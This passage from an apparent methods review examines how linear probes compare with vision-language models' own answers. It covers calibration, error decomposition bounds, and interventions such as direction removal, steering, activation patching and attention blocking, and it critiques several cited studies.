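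Only the depth task's readout needed training, so labelled examples cannot explain the gaps on the other tasks. On four of the tasks, Fu and colleagues also applied the readouts to the projector's output and the language model's layers, where they mostly kept working until the last layer. Fine-tuning the language model usually raised accuracy more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector. These results are good evidence that the encoder was not the main obstacle in these models.

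The comparison still favours the readout, because the researchers specified which patches it should compare and how. The VLM had to find the printed dots, read the letters beside them and work out from the question what "corresponds" meant. The 45-point gap on the first task includes failures at all of those steps.

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained linear probes on the outputs of the encoder, the projector and the language model, averaging the vectors in each output. The results below are for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, in percent.

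| Task | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Output probe | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects (Pascal VOC) | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Counting from 1 to 4 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| Dog breeds | 90.4 | 87.2 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| Bird species | 90.0 | 85.0 | 22.5 | 18.0 |

The output probe scores almost as badly on breeds and species as the model's answers do. The breed has already become hard to decode at the language model's output, although averaging over all output tokens may have hidden some of it. The model therefore does not seem to carry the breed to its output and then write something else.

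Chandhok and colleagues suggest that the model never learned to connect these visual features with words. Only about 1,100 of LLaVA's 665,000 fine-tuning examples (0.17%) concern dog breeds, whereas the probe learned from photographs labelled by breed. A person can tell two breeds apart in photographs without knowing what either is called, and it would be odd to say that this person knows the names but fails to use them. A larger language model helped, with the 34-billion-parameter version naming 49.4% of the breeds, while the encoder probe stayed near 90%.

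On spatial questions, such as whether one object is above another, the model's own answers are more accurate than the encoder and projector probes. Chandhok and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in the encoders. A simpler explanation is that averaging the patch features removes position information from the probes' input, while the model receives the patches unaveraged. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), which also probes averaged features, more cautiously treats scores near those obtained with shuffled labels as limited recovery by its probes, not as proof that the information is missing.

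### The document study and its gap

Kawasaki and colleagues defined the gap explicitly for their yes-or-no questions about document images:

gap = (highest probe accuracy at any layer) − (accuracy of the model's answers).

At each layer of the language model, the researchers trained four probes: one on the average of the image tokens, one on the average of the question tokens, one on the average of all tokens, and one on the last token alone. The table shows the last-token probes' results for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. For the final column, the researchers first fine-tuned the whole language model on the task and then trained new probes.

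| Task | Model's answers (%) | Best probe (%) | Gap (points) | Gap after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 68.0 | 92.8 | 24.8 | 4.3 |
| Spelling of a printed word | 54.4 | 79.8 | 25.4 | 16.3 |
| Type of a boxed page element | 66.5 | 92.9 | 26.4 | 9.5 |
| Comparisons in charts | 63.3 | 70.5 | 7.1 | 5.6 |

Most of the gap for colours and shapes disappeared once the model, like the probe, had learned from labelled examples. Kawasaki and colleagues emphasise that some gap remained on every task, so a lack of fine-tuning cannot fully explain it. The size of the remaining gap depended on how the model was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning only the lower and middle layers cut the spelling gap to 10.0 points, and fine-tuning the middle layers and then the lower ones cut the gap for colours and shapes to 2.5 points.

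*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found a similar pattern with the slant of textured surfaces. Probes on the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B explained over 99% of the variation in slant from the first layer on, but the model's own answers failed when it had not been trained on the task. VLMs trained directly on the task did reasonably well.

Picking the best layer on the test items also inflates the gap between the probe and the model's own answer, but only slightly here. With 10,000 test items, the best of 64 chance-level probes would score about one point above chance.

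The choice of questions matters more. Kawasaki and colleagues kept only the 22% of questions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller model from the same family, had answered wrongly. Models from one family probably share some mistakes, so this filter lowers the larger model's accuracy. It may also help the probe. If the 3B model is wrong on every yes-or-no question in the training set, the opposite of its answer is always right. To the extent that the two models agree, a probe could then do well by detecting which answer the larger model favors and reversing it. Gemma3 and LLaVA-NeXT also had gaps between the probe's accuracy and their own on these questions, so being related to the 3B model doesn't fully explain the gap.

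The probe's signal may also come from the question text. One spelling question asks whether the text in the image is "Spencerlan", a misreading of "Spencerian". Because "Spencerlan" is not a word, "no" is the better guess even without the image. Probes on the question's tokens often did well in the early layers, but Kawasaki and colleagues report no text-only baseline. The word counts in *Senses Wide Shut* showed how much such cues can contribute, and *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that readable information can overstate a VLM's reliance on the image unless researchers also test without the image.

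### When the answer hides a good ranking

A model's scores can separate questions whose answer is "yes" from those whose answer is "no" even when many of its answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever its score for "yes" is higher than its score for "no". On two questions whose answer is "yes", the "yes" score is higher by 6 and 5. On two whose answer is "no", it is higher by 4 and 3. The model answers "yes" to all four and gets two right, but it would get all four right if it answered "yes" only when the difference was above 4.5.

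Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found almost exactly this in text-only language models. They gave the models a set of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and a single change of meaning made the other half invalid. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

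A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, on logical structures that were not in its training data. This figure can't be compared with the model's 50% accuracy to show hidden knowledge, because AUROC measures only ranking, while accuracy also depends on the threshold. The difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.89, but the whole distribution of differences lay above zero, by about 4.6 standard deviations.

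| Readout of Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | 50.0 |
| The model's scores with one fitted threshold | 81.0 |
| The model's answers after four worked examples in the prompt | 81.9 |
| Linear probe | 89.8 |

Villuri and colleagues fitted the threshold on different logical structures from the ones they tested. This threshold alone reduces the apparent gap between the probe and the model's own answer from 39.8 points to 8.8, so about four fifths of the gap can be closed without access to hidden states. The four worked examples had much the same effect, moving the centre of the distribution almost exactly to zero.

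The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, instead lost points because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". Its accuracy was 84.8% on free replies, but 94.3% when its answer was taken to be whichever of the two words it scored higher. A study that counted unreadable replies as wrong would have reported a gap of about 9 points that came only from the format.

Comparing a probe with the model's scores therefore separates three situations in which the answers are near chance:

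| Ranking by the model's scores | Ranking by the probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| good | good | The threshold is wrong, and one fitted number should help |
| near chance | good | The information is in the hidden states, but the output scores do not reflect it |
| near chance | near chance | The probe finds nothing to recover |

A second task gave results close to those in the bottom row. The models had to judge where an ant ended up after a list of moves on a grid, and the researchers chose the false positions so that a candidate position alone did not reveal whether it was correct. On long paths, the models' scores had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe had 0.58. On short paths, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70, so the probe did add some information there.

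It is unclear how much the same treatment would shrink VLM gaps. Fu and colleagues found similar letter choices with and without the image, which suggests a strong output bias, but the underlying ranking may also be poor. In their medical study, Nourbakhsh and colleagues took the most probable option instead of the written reply, which closed only about a quarter of the gap. They did not fit a threshold, so a bias towards one option would have remained.

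### Problems where the model should beat the probe

In *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025) tested whether VLMs do better than a linear probe on their own encoder at hard visual puzzles called Bongard problems. One would expect them to, because a VLM can compute things that a linear classifier cannot. Each problem shows six images that follow a rule, such as a person jumping on a motorcycle, and six that do not. The model must decide whether a new image follows the rule.

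Vompa and colleagues' probe averages the encoder's vectors for each image into one vector, then averages the vectors of the six positive images into one point and those of the six negative images into another. The new image gets the class of the closer point. They call the probe's accuracy the linear separability ceiling. Comparing it with the accuracy of the model's own answers is unusually fair, because the probe uses no labelled examples beyond the twelve images the model also receives.

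Most models did not score significantly above their ceiling. Phi-3.5-vision answered 59.0% of one set of problems correctly, against a ceiling of 84.0%. Pixtral did beat its ceiling, scoring 79.4% against 76.0%, as did Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scored 93.6% against 86.8%. Human participants scored 91.0%.

"Ceiling" is a misleading name for this score because models can exceed it, and a better linear classifier might too. Vompa and colleagues also report an "alignment gap" whenever a model is not significantly better than the probe, even if the two tie. The result depends heavily on the prompt. Phi's accuracy rose from 59.0% to 79.4% when the images were grouped by category at the end of the prompt instead of mixed with the text, so most of its shortfall came from the layout.

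Training a few extra input vectors, placed after the images, raised Phi's accuracy to 94.2%. The causal mask means that these vectors cannot change the image tokens, so the gain must have come from how the model processed information it already had. On a second set, about what people do with objects, the same method reached 63.2%, below the ceiling of 71.9%. Reaching 78.6% on that set required updating the model's weights.

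A different kind of shortfall appears when an answer depends on several facts. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, showed VLMs a grid of cards, each with a cost, a weight, a colour, a type and a list of compatible items. With eight cards, the model had to choose three that fit the budgets and could be used together. Gemma-3-27B read every fact correctly when it saw one card at a time, but only 19.75% of its choices met all the conditions. (There are 56 ways to choose three cards from eight, so guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.)

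Reading a card shown alone is easier than finding it in a grid, so Dai and colleagues also asked four smaller models about each fact with the whole grid in view. Qwen2.5-VL-3B got every fact right on 362 of 400 grids but chose a valid set on only 5.8% of those 362. Finding the right cards was not the main difficulty either. When the prompt described the three target cards, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named them correctly in 97.5% of cases, compared with 12.25% when it had to work out which three to choose.

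Gemma-3-27B chose correctly only 33.5% of the time even when the facts were written out as text, so much of the difficulty did not come from vision. Probes on the last token could also recover information about which cards belonged to the solution, one card at a time.

The study shows why a probe for a single fact is a poor benchmark for a question that combines several. Even if a probe reads each of eight facts with 95% accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets all eight right only 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and the costs still have to be added up. If the probes succeed but the model answers such a question wrongly, the model may have failed to combine the facts, in which case it would be wrong to call them "unused".

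### Estimating how many errors have the evidence inside

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate what share of a model's errors occur even though its hidden states contain the evidence for the right answer. A gap in accuracy does not measure this share. The paper divides errors into representation failures, where the hidden states lack that evidence, and utilisation failures, where the evidence is present but the model still answers wrongly. They tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,074 photographs from VAW, with questions about the colour, material or shape of one object.

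Their probe, VELens, starts from the logit lens. For the question "What is the colour of the traffic light?" with the correct answer "red", it works as follows:

1. Take the image tokens inside the annotated box around the traffic light.
2. At each layer, use the logit lens to rank every word in the vocabulary for each of these tokens.
3. Compute the share of competing colour words that rank below "red". If 9 of the 10 other colours rank lower, the score is 0.9. (The method also counts variants such as "Red".)
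4. Average the scores over the tokens in the box, which gives one number per layer.
5. Give these numbers to a logistic regression, which decides whether there is evidence for "red".

A second probe checks that the tokens in the box represent a traffic light. VELens reports evidence only if both probes do.

This design uses one number per layer instead of thousands of entries per hidden state, so it can memorise little of its training data. A version shared by all colours can even judge a colour it was not trained on. For LLaVA, the AUROC on colour was 0.97, against 0.93 for an ordinary linear probe. For Qwen, the advantage was small on colour (0.94 against 0.92) and absent on material (0.94 for both methods).

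VELens detected evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. These are the estimated shares of each model's errors that are utilisation failures. Because the probe sometimes misses evidence and sometimes detects evidence that isn't there, Veikherman and colleagues also derive bounds on these shares.

Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present, and a the share in which the probe detects it. Let s be the chance that the probe detects evidence when it is present, and f the chance that it reports evidence when there is none. Then

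a = sμ + f(1 − μ).

If s and f were known, one could solve for μ. They are not, because nobody can observe whether the evidence is really there. The researchers therefore altered the images. Blurring everything except the object should make the evidence clearer, and adding noise to the object should make it weaker. Let d be the share of the original errors in which the probe detects evidence after the blurring, and n the share in which it detects none after the noise. The theorem states that

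1 − (1 − a)/n ≤ μ ≤ a/d.

It assumes probe dominance, which means that s ≥ d and 1 − f ≥ n. The probe must detect evidence that is present at least as often as it detects any after the blurring, and when evidence is absent, it must find none at least as often as it finds none after the noise. The errors without a detection include those where the evidence is absent and the probe correctly finds none, so 1 − a ≥ (1 − f)(1 − μ) ≥ n(1 − μ), which rearranges to the lower bound. Similarly, a ≥ sμ ≥ dμ gives the upper bound.

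For LLaVA, the paper reports that the probe detected evidence in 86.5% of the errors with the original images and 88.8% with the blurred backgrounds. The upper bound is therefore

0.865 / 0.888 = 97.4%.

By the paper's definition, the detection rate of 86.5% should equal the estimate of 84.4%, but the two figures may come from different samples or averages. Using 84.4% gives an upper bound of 95.0%. The lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. With a at 84.4%, LLaVA's lower bound corresponds to n of about 69%, since 1 − 0.156/0.693 = 0.775.

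The bounds depend on the assumption. The lower bound of 77.5% requires that the probe falsely detect evidence in at most about 31% of the errors where there is none. If that rate were 60%, the lower bound would fall to 61%, and at 80% it would fall to 22%.

One of the paper's results suggests that the probe's false-alarm rate is low. When noise almost destroyed the object, the probe detected evidence in only 10.4% of the errors. But this noise also hides what the object is. In an ordinary photograph, the tokens on a banana may rank "yellow" highly because bananas are usually yellow, even if the lighting hides its colour. The probe could then report evidence for the right answer that did not come from this banana's colour. Measuring the false-alarm rate separately for objects with unusual colours would help to settle this.

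The upper bound has a similar weakness. If the evidence were present in all of LLaVA's errors and the probe missed some of it, s would be 86.5%. That is below 88.8%, so the assumption excludes this case without any test of it.

The probe also checks only one candidate, the correct answer, while the model has to choose among 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes. If the probe wrongly accepted each of the ten other colours 10% of the time, independently, it would accept at least one of them in 65% of images (1 − 0.9¹⁰). So when the probe accepts "red" and the model answers "green", this does not show that the hidden states held stronger evidence for red than for green. Running the probe on the model's wrong answer as well would show how often the evidence for the correct answer was stronger.

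The annotated box gives the probe another advantage, because it marks the location of the traffic light, which the model has to find by itself. If the model answers wrongly because it used the wrong object, the error would count as a utilisation failure. That may be a reasonable use of the term, but it includes more than cases where the model found the colour and didn't use it.

Some of the answers marked wrong may be correct. The researchers merged VAW's detailed labels into the shorter lists, sometimes oddly. "Octagonal" becomes "triangular", and "off white" becomes "gray" although "ivory" becomes "white". A model that calls an off-white wall "white" is therefore marked wrong, and if the probe finds some support for "gray", the item counts as unused evidence.

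Veikherman and colleagues chose the three attributes because a single region of the picture is enough to determine each one. They say that relations and counting would need a substantially extended probe, so the 84.4% should not be read as a figure for VLM errors in general.

They also tested the diagnosis by increasing attention from the text tokens to the image tokens inside the object's box. They added 2 to these attention scores, which multiplies the weights by e² ≈ 7.4 before they are rescaled to sum to one. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had detected evidence and 12% of the other errors, but it also made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong. Liu et al. (2026) likewise report in *Seeing but Not Believing* that highlighting the relevant regions raised accuracy in four families of VLMs.

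The difference between 25.2% and 12% fits the diagnosis, since attention to an object can help only if its tokens contain useful information. The same difference would also appear if the probe had picked out the easier images, where the object is large and well lit. Three quarters of the errors with detected evidence stayed wrong, so a lack of attention to the object is at most part of the problem. Some of the 12% may be luck, because a model that switches at random from a wrong shape to one of the other four options is right a quarter of the time. In the rest, the probe probably missed evidence that was there.

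### Measuring the gap fairly

A fair comparison gives the model and the probe the same items, the same possible answers and, as far as possible, the same help.

The prompt should list the answers that the probe can choose from, in an order that varies between items, as Veikherman and colleagues did. The researcher then records the model's scores for only these answers and takes the highest, so every item gets a valid answer. Replacing a multi-token answer with a single-token label avoids having to combine token scores for answers of different lengths, but it adds the step of matching labels to answers.

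Next comes the correction for bias. With two answers, this is a single threshold on the difference between their scores. With K answers, the researcher can add one constant to each score:

ŷ = argmax(sₖ + cₖ),

where sₖ is the model's score for answer k. Fitting the constants on the probe's training items gives the model access to the same labels, but only K − 1 of the constants matter, because adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. They can remove a preference for some answers but cannot teach the model a new visual distinction. A linear probe, by contrast, fits thousands of weights.

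One can correct the model's answer without labels by subtracting its scores for a blank image from its scores for the real one. Suppose the scores for A to D are 3.0, 2.5, 1.0 and 0.5 with the real image, and 2.8, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 with the blank one. The model answers A, but the real image raises B's score the most, by 1.3, so the corrected answer is B. The subtraction removes helpful biases along with harmful ones, so it can lower accuracy on questions where the answer favored without the image is usually right.

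Adding a few worked examples to the prompt is another option and can also make the task clearer. In a VLM, each example adds an image and often hundreds of tokens, and a model that handles several images badly may do worse with examples than without them. For the strictest comparison, the researcher fine-tunes the model on the probe's training items. Fine-tuning changes the hidden states, so the researcher should compare the original probe with the original model, and a new probe with the fine-tuned model.

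For the probe, the layer and position should come from validation items, and both sides need the text-only baseline from the previous section.

It is best to report the gap in two steps, from the free answer to the calibrated scores and from the calibrated scores to the probe. In the study by Villuri and colleagues, the first step accounts for 31.0 of the 39.8 points.

The items behind the gap are worth counting too. Suppose a probe and a calibrated model answer the same 200 questions:

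| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 130 | 40 |
| Probe wrong | 10 | 20 |

The probe scores 85% and the model 70%. The gap is (40 − 10)/200 = 15 points, with a standard error of √(50 − 30²/200)/200, or about 3.4 points, if the items are independent. Only the 40 items in the upper right corner, which the probe alone got right, are candidates for information that the model encoded but did not use, and a few of those will be lucky guesses. The 10 items in the lower left corner are also worth examining, because the model answered them correctly but the probe failed to decode the answer.

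## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

When a probe is right on items that the model gets wrong, the hidden states may contain information that doesn't affect the model's answer. To test this, researchers intervene by changing the model's hidden states or attention and checking whether the answer changes.

A probe can read information from a hidden state that the model doesn't use. For example, most traffic lights have red at the top and green at the bottom. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, h₁ for the colour of the lit lamp (1 for red, −1 for green) and h₂ for its position (1 for top, −1 for bottom). A red light gives (1, 1) and a green one gives (−1, −1). The later layers use h₁ as the score for "red" and ignore h₂. A probe can predict the colour perfectly from h₁, h₂ or their sum, so its accuracy doesn't show which entry the model uses. Setting each entry to zero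 in turn does show this. Removing h₂ leaves the answer unchanged, while removing h₁ makes the score for "red" 0 for both colours, so the model can't tell them apart.

Researchers use four main interventions:

| Intervention | What a changed answer suggests | What else could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a direction from the hidden state | The model needs something along that direction | The direction also carried another property, or the removal did general damage |
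| Adding a multiple of a direction | The direction can influence the answer | The new state is unlike any that the model normally produces |
| Replacing hidden states with those from another image | The answer depends on something in those states | The two images also differ in other ways |
| Blocking attention from text tokens to image tokens | The answer depends on information that takes this route | The block also stopped other visual information |

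### Removing a direction

Let d be a direction of length 1, for example the probe's weights for "red" minus its weights for "green", divided by the length of the result. Let μ be the average hidden state. Removing the direction replaces h with

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d,

the formula that *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses to remove information about a model's output language. Afterwards every hidden state has the same value along d.

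In the traffic-light example, μ is (0, 0). Removing d = (0, 1) from (1, 1) leaves (1, 0), and the model still answers "red". But a probe with a penalty on large weights would use both entries equally, so its direction would be (0.71, 0.71). Removing that direction from (1, 1) leaves (0, 0), and the model can no longer answer. The removed direction also contained the colour, so this failure does not show that the model had used the lamp's position.

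In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed probe directions from BERT's representations. One projection often leaves some of the label readable, so they trained a probe, removed its directions, trained another, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal.

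| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction without the property (%) | Word prediction without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Names of people, places and the like | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Removing information about where phrases start did not hurt BERT's predictions, although a probe could detect this property with accuracy well above the 59% achieved by always giving the more common label. This result is less surprising given that the word BERT had to predict was in its input. When the researchers masked that word, removing the same property lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random removal did. Whether a model uses a property can therefore depend on the task.

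The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two methods that remove about one direction per class. Word prediction accuracy fell to 79.5% and 86.8% with these methods, compared with about 94% when random directions were removed. Grammatical relations still seem to matter for word prediction, but the loss is 7 to 15 points rather than 87. With the original method, removing random directions reduced accuracy more than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties they tested.

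### Adding a direction or replacing hidden states

Adding a direction v to the hidden state h, often called steering, replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* instead removes the hidden state's component along one concept's direction and adds it along another's, so the size of the change depends on the hidden state. Changing the answer as intended shows that the direction can influence it, but not that the model normally produces such a state, a distinction that *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) emphasises.

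Adding a probe's direction to the model's representations can show that the model uses that direction only if the model's answer also changes. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) added a probe's direction for an object's position, but measured the change in the probe's own output. It compared this change with the effect of a control vector of the same length, chosen so that the probe could not detect it. Adding a linear probe's own direction must change the probe's output even if the model ignores that direction, so the result does not show that the model uses it, although the paper presents it as strong evidence.

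Replacing hidden states avoids artificial vectors, because the new states come from a real run of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that removal shows whether the model needs the information, while replacement shows whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) exchanged states between paired safe and unsafe inputs in three VLMs. In early layers, the states at the changed image region or word affected the verdict. From layer 44, 18 or 26, depending on the model, the last token's state affected it instead. The pattern appeared in both directions, from safe to unsafe and from unsafe to safe, which general disruption would not easily explain.

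Replacing only the component along one direction can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. Adapted to the traffic light, a red light gives (1, 0, 1) and a green one gives (−1, 0, −1). The first entry is the lamp's position, which the later layers ignore. The second is always zero in normal use, and the third is the colour. The score for "red" is 2h₂ + h₃, which is 1 for the red light. Replacing the red light's component along (0.71, 0.71, 0) with the green light's changes the state to (0, −1, 1). The score is then −2 + 1 = −1, so the model answers "green". The intervention changed the answer through the second entry, which never varies in normal use.

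To detect this, one can keep only the part of the direction that later layers use, here (0, 1, 0), and repeat the replacement. Both lights have a zero in that position, so nothing changes. One can also compare the effect with that of replacing the whole state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a text-model experiment in which replacing one direction in a layer lowered a score difference by 46.7%, while replacing the layer's whole output changed it by 8%. Such a mismatch is a warning sign but not proof, because a direction that the original researchers had validated also had a larger effect than the whole state.

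### Blocking attention

Researchers block attention from text to image tokens by setting the attention scores between them to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) uses this method to trace how information moves between the image, the question and the last token. If blocking attention changes the answer about the traffic light, that answer depended on information the text tokens get from the image, but not necessarily on the colour that the probe reads.

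Blocking selected image tokens is a more specific test. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (Liu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) ranked the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B by their attention links with the text. Blocking the lowest-ranked 90% hardly changed accuracy, but blocking the top 10% cut it by more than half on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs.

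Blocking attention sometimes corrected an answer. When the researchers tried mask sizes from 10 to 90% and counted an image as correct if any size gave the right answer, accuracy on the RealWorldQA benchmark rose from 55.6% to 61.6%. The higher figure is an upper limit because they used the right answer to choose the mask and gave the model several attempts. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman and colleagues strengthened attention instead of blocking it.

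### The counting study

El-Shangiti and colleagues combined probes with steering to study why VLMs miscount. They used InternVL2 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 8 billion. Their data included photographs from CountBench and four synthetic datasets of 1,170 images each. The synthetic images show one to nine shapes on a white background, with uniform or varied colours and shapes.

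Their probes for true counts, stated counts and errors read the last token's hidden states. For the two counts, they compared four types:

- **Linear:** a single weighted sum, rounded to a whole number.
- **Logistic:** one weighted sum for each possible count.
- **Circular:** two weighted sums that define a point on a plane, whose angle gives the count, like the hand of a clock.
- **Neural network:** one hidden layer of 512 units.

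The probe that used a single weighted sum did poorly, especially in later layers. The other three types of probe exceeded an F1 score of 80% for both counts (F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found). The true count became readable in earlier layers than the stated count, which was usually most readable near the last layer.

Error detectors for InternVL2-1B had F1 scores above 90%, but the model was wrong on 70 to 76% of the synthetic images. If errors are the positive class, flagging every answer as wrong would already give an F1 of 83 to 87%. The researchers suspect that the detectors they trained on the vision encoder mostly recognised crowded images, where mistakes are common. Detectors trained on the last token could use the same shortcut.

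To compare the probes for true and stated counts, they measured how closely the main directions of the two sets of weights line up. The score is

(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ) / k,

where each ρ is 1 if a pair of directions coincides and 0 if they are perpendicular. The circular and neural-network probes scored near 0, and the linear types scored higher but still showed limited overlap. El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the model stores the true count along different directions from those behind its answer. The traffic-light example shows a weakness in this argument: the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular but predict the same label perfectly. The paper doesn't report the overlap between two probes for the true count trained on different images, which would show how low the score can fall when the label is the same.

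The steering experiment used only InternVL2-1B. For an image with true count y and stated count ŷ, the direction was

d = (w_y − w_ŷ) / ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖,

where w_y holds the logistic probe's weights for count y. The researchers added d to the last token's hidden state, multiplied by α and by the root mean square of the state's entries. With 896 entries, α = 30 adds a vector about as long as the hidden state itself, and they tried values from 5 to 65.

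On images with varied colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to a peak near 46%. On two other datasets, it rose by about 6 to 8 points. Random directions left accuracy about the same or lowered it, and even the probe's direction lowered it when α was too large. These results are good evidence that the direction can influence the stated count, but weaker evidence that the model could have corrected itself, because the researchers used the true count to choose the direction for each image. Using the probe's prediction to choose the direction would test whether the model could have done so.

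Their practical correction uses a second prompt instead of changing hidden states. When a detector flags an answer, this prompt repeats the answer, calls it "definitely wrong" and asks for the correct count. The table gives accuracy in percent for prompting again only on flagged images, on every image, or on as many random images as were flagged.

| Model and images | First answer | Flagged answers | Random answers | All answers |
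|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B, varied colours and shapes | 26.5 | 31.8 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| InternVL2-4B, varied colours and shapes | 34.6 | 50.2 | 45.7 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, varied colours and shapes | 79.3 | 83.8 | 80.3 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, CountBench | 79.9 | 88.6 | 81.1 | 89.0 |

The detector's largest gain is 15.6 points, in the second row, but prompting again on every image did slightly better there. Across the synthetic datasets, the detector gained 5.3 points on average and prompting again on every image gained 3.4. Nearly all of that difference comes from InternVL2-1B. For the other three models, the average advantage is 0.3 points, although the detector still needs fewer second prompts.

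InternVL2-1B corrected about 8 to 17% of the errors that the detector rightly flagged. Choosing at random among the other eight counts would correct 12.5%, so the second prompt may have done little more than make this model guess again. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 25 to 61%, which guessing can't explain. Like the output correction in *Senses Wide Shut*, this result shows that a probe's signal can be useful, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses that signal.

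### The causal probing study

Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, steered six VLMs towards four kinds of concept: entities such as "cat", visual styles, emotions, and abstract concepts such as "justice". They used 100 image pairs to compute each concept vector,

v = average of h(image with the concept) − h(image without it),

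from the last token's hidden state at each layer. They then added v at one layer at a time, usually with α = 1, while the model described a new image. Adding "fish" to a picture of fruit and a glass of water, for example, made a model describe a glass that seemed to contain a fish. GPT-4o judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

The spread in the table is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, computed over the layers. It is near 0 if steering works in only a few layers and 1 if it works equally well in all of them.

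| Concept | Success at the best layer (%) | Spread over layers | Most effective layers in Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 58.7 | 0.07 | two peaks, in the middle and near the end |
| Visual style | 25.7 | 0.34 | widely spread |
| Emotion | 75.4 | 0.34 | middle |
| Abstract concept | 25.3 | 0.43 | late |

Success and spread are averages over the six models. The most effective layers were similar for both sizes of Gemma 3 but differed between model families.

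Deng and colleagues conclude that VLMs store entities locally and spread abstract concepts over many layers, but the categories also differ in their data and prompts. The entity pairs show the same photograph before and after an edit that removes one object, while the pairs for "peace" contrast scenes such as doves and battlefields. For emotions, the model had to describe the emotional atmosphere, which invites emotion words and may have raised the success rate.

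Raising α from 0.1 to 1 improved steering success. At α = 5, steering worked well in middle layers but failed in the last ones. Subtracting an entity's vector made the model mention the entity less often, which suggests that mentioning it depends on something in that direction. Yet the paper's "logit boost" for the entity's name rose to between a million and a hundred million. Deng and colleagues think the model compensates by attending more to the image. A simpler explanation may be that the subtraction raised every word's score. The boost is e^(new score − old score), so raising every score by 20 would produce a boost of 485 million without changing any probability.

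They also measured faithfulness,

ρ = (score change from adding v) / (score change from real images with the concept).

If real cats raise the score for "cat" by 4 points and adding the vector v raises it by 3.6, the faithfulness ρ is 0.9. Deng and colleagues report values from 0.78 to 0.98, with the lowest for abstract concepts. The vector is the average difference in hidden states between images with and without the concept. Near the final layer, scores are almost a weighted sum of the hidden state, so adding v must reproduce the average score difference almost exactly on the same pairs. High faithfulness is more informative in earlier layers. Deng and colleagues take their values as strong evidence that the vectors represent the concepts, but they don't say which layers the values come from.

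The study reports no random-direction control, but each emotion's vector raised the scores of that emotion's words most, which is evidence that the vectors are specific.

### FLIP: varying the strength

A single successful intervention might be a lucky disturbance. Juanico and Atienza (2026), in *FLIP*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, propose testing many strengths to separate structured effects from general disruption. FLIP changes the hidden state z just before the model computes its output scores, by raising every entry below a threshold ϑ to that threshold:

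z′ = max(z, ϑ).

Raising every value below ϑ = −0.5 to that threshold, for example, turns (2, −1, 0.5, −3) into (2, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The researchers applied this operation to Qwen3-VL-4B on 7,056 pairs of a photograph and a kind of object. The model had to draw boxes around the objects and, in a separate prompt, count them. Recall, the share of objects for which it drew a sufficiently accurate box, hardly changed at very low thresholds. It rose by 2.7 points at ϑ = −5 and by 5.9 points at ϑ = 0, then fell by 53 points at ϑ = 1.

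Juanico and Atienza treat an effect as structured only if it meets four criteria:

1. The gain appears over a limited range of strengths, between no effect and collapse.
2. Better detection goes with smaller counting errors.
3. Shuffling the entries of the hidden state destroys the gain.
4. A different task, here whether one object is left of another, does not show the same gain.

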